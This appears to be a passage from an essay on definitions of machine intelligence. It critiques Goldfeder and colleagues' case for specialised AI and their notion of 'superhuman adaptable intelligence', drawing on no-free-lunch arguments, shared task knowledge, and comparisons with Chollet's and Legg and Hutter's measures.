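Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI should specialise too. They argue from the no-free-lunch theorems, and add that a system with finite energy has less of it for each task as the number of tasks grows, with the share approaching zero as that number goes to infinity. They write that the AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, which achieved its gains in protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one problem.

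The energy argument depends on the assumption that tasks have little in common. Suppose that each of ten tasks requires 100 bits of knowledge, and that 80 of those bits are the same for all of them. Ten specialists need 1,000 bits in total, while one generalist needs 80 + 10 × 20, or 280. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning tasks together can help when they share structure, but can also make performance worse when they compete for the same parameters. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and it can't be determined from the no-free-lunch theorems, because they average over problems that share nothing. For a single important task such as protein folding, it's still reasonable to expect the best specialist to outperform a generalist.

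Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal that is less specialised than their title suggests. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the capacity to adapt to exceed people at anything people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. Most people would call such a system general, because it would be extremely good at learning new domains within our universe. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that this is only a dispute about words, arguing that a misleading name for a whole field's goal can lead researchers to aim too narrowly, for example at imitating people.

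They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, mentioning economic value and social agreement among the possibilities. The choice would determine which systems count as most intelligent, much as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter's measure.

Their view of the tilt is close to Barta's. They write that a system built to adapt quickly needs strong assumptions about the world, and suggest that it learn these from large amounts of unlabelled data. It could then use a model of the world to plan its actions. Learning the assumptions from data would give the system a prior tilted towards our universe without anyone having to write down the equations.

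But they measure intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills, and speed doesn't distinguish a good learner from one that already knew most of the answer. They describe their definition as most similar to Chollet's, but it omits the prior knowledge that his formula includes. If one system learns a task in an hour because it trained on thousands of similar tasks, and another takes a day with no such preparation, the first is more adaptable by their measure. The first system would be useful to Barta, but its speed wouldn't tell him how many of the 90 bits it started with.
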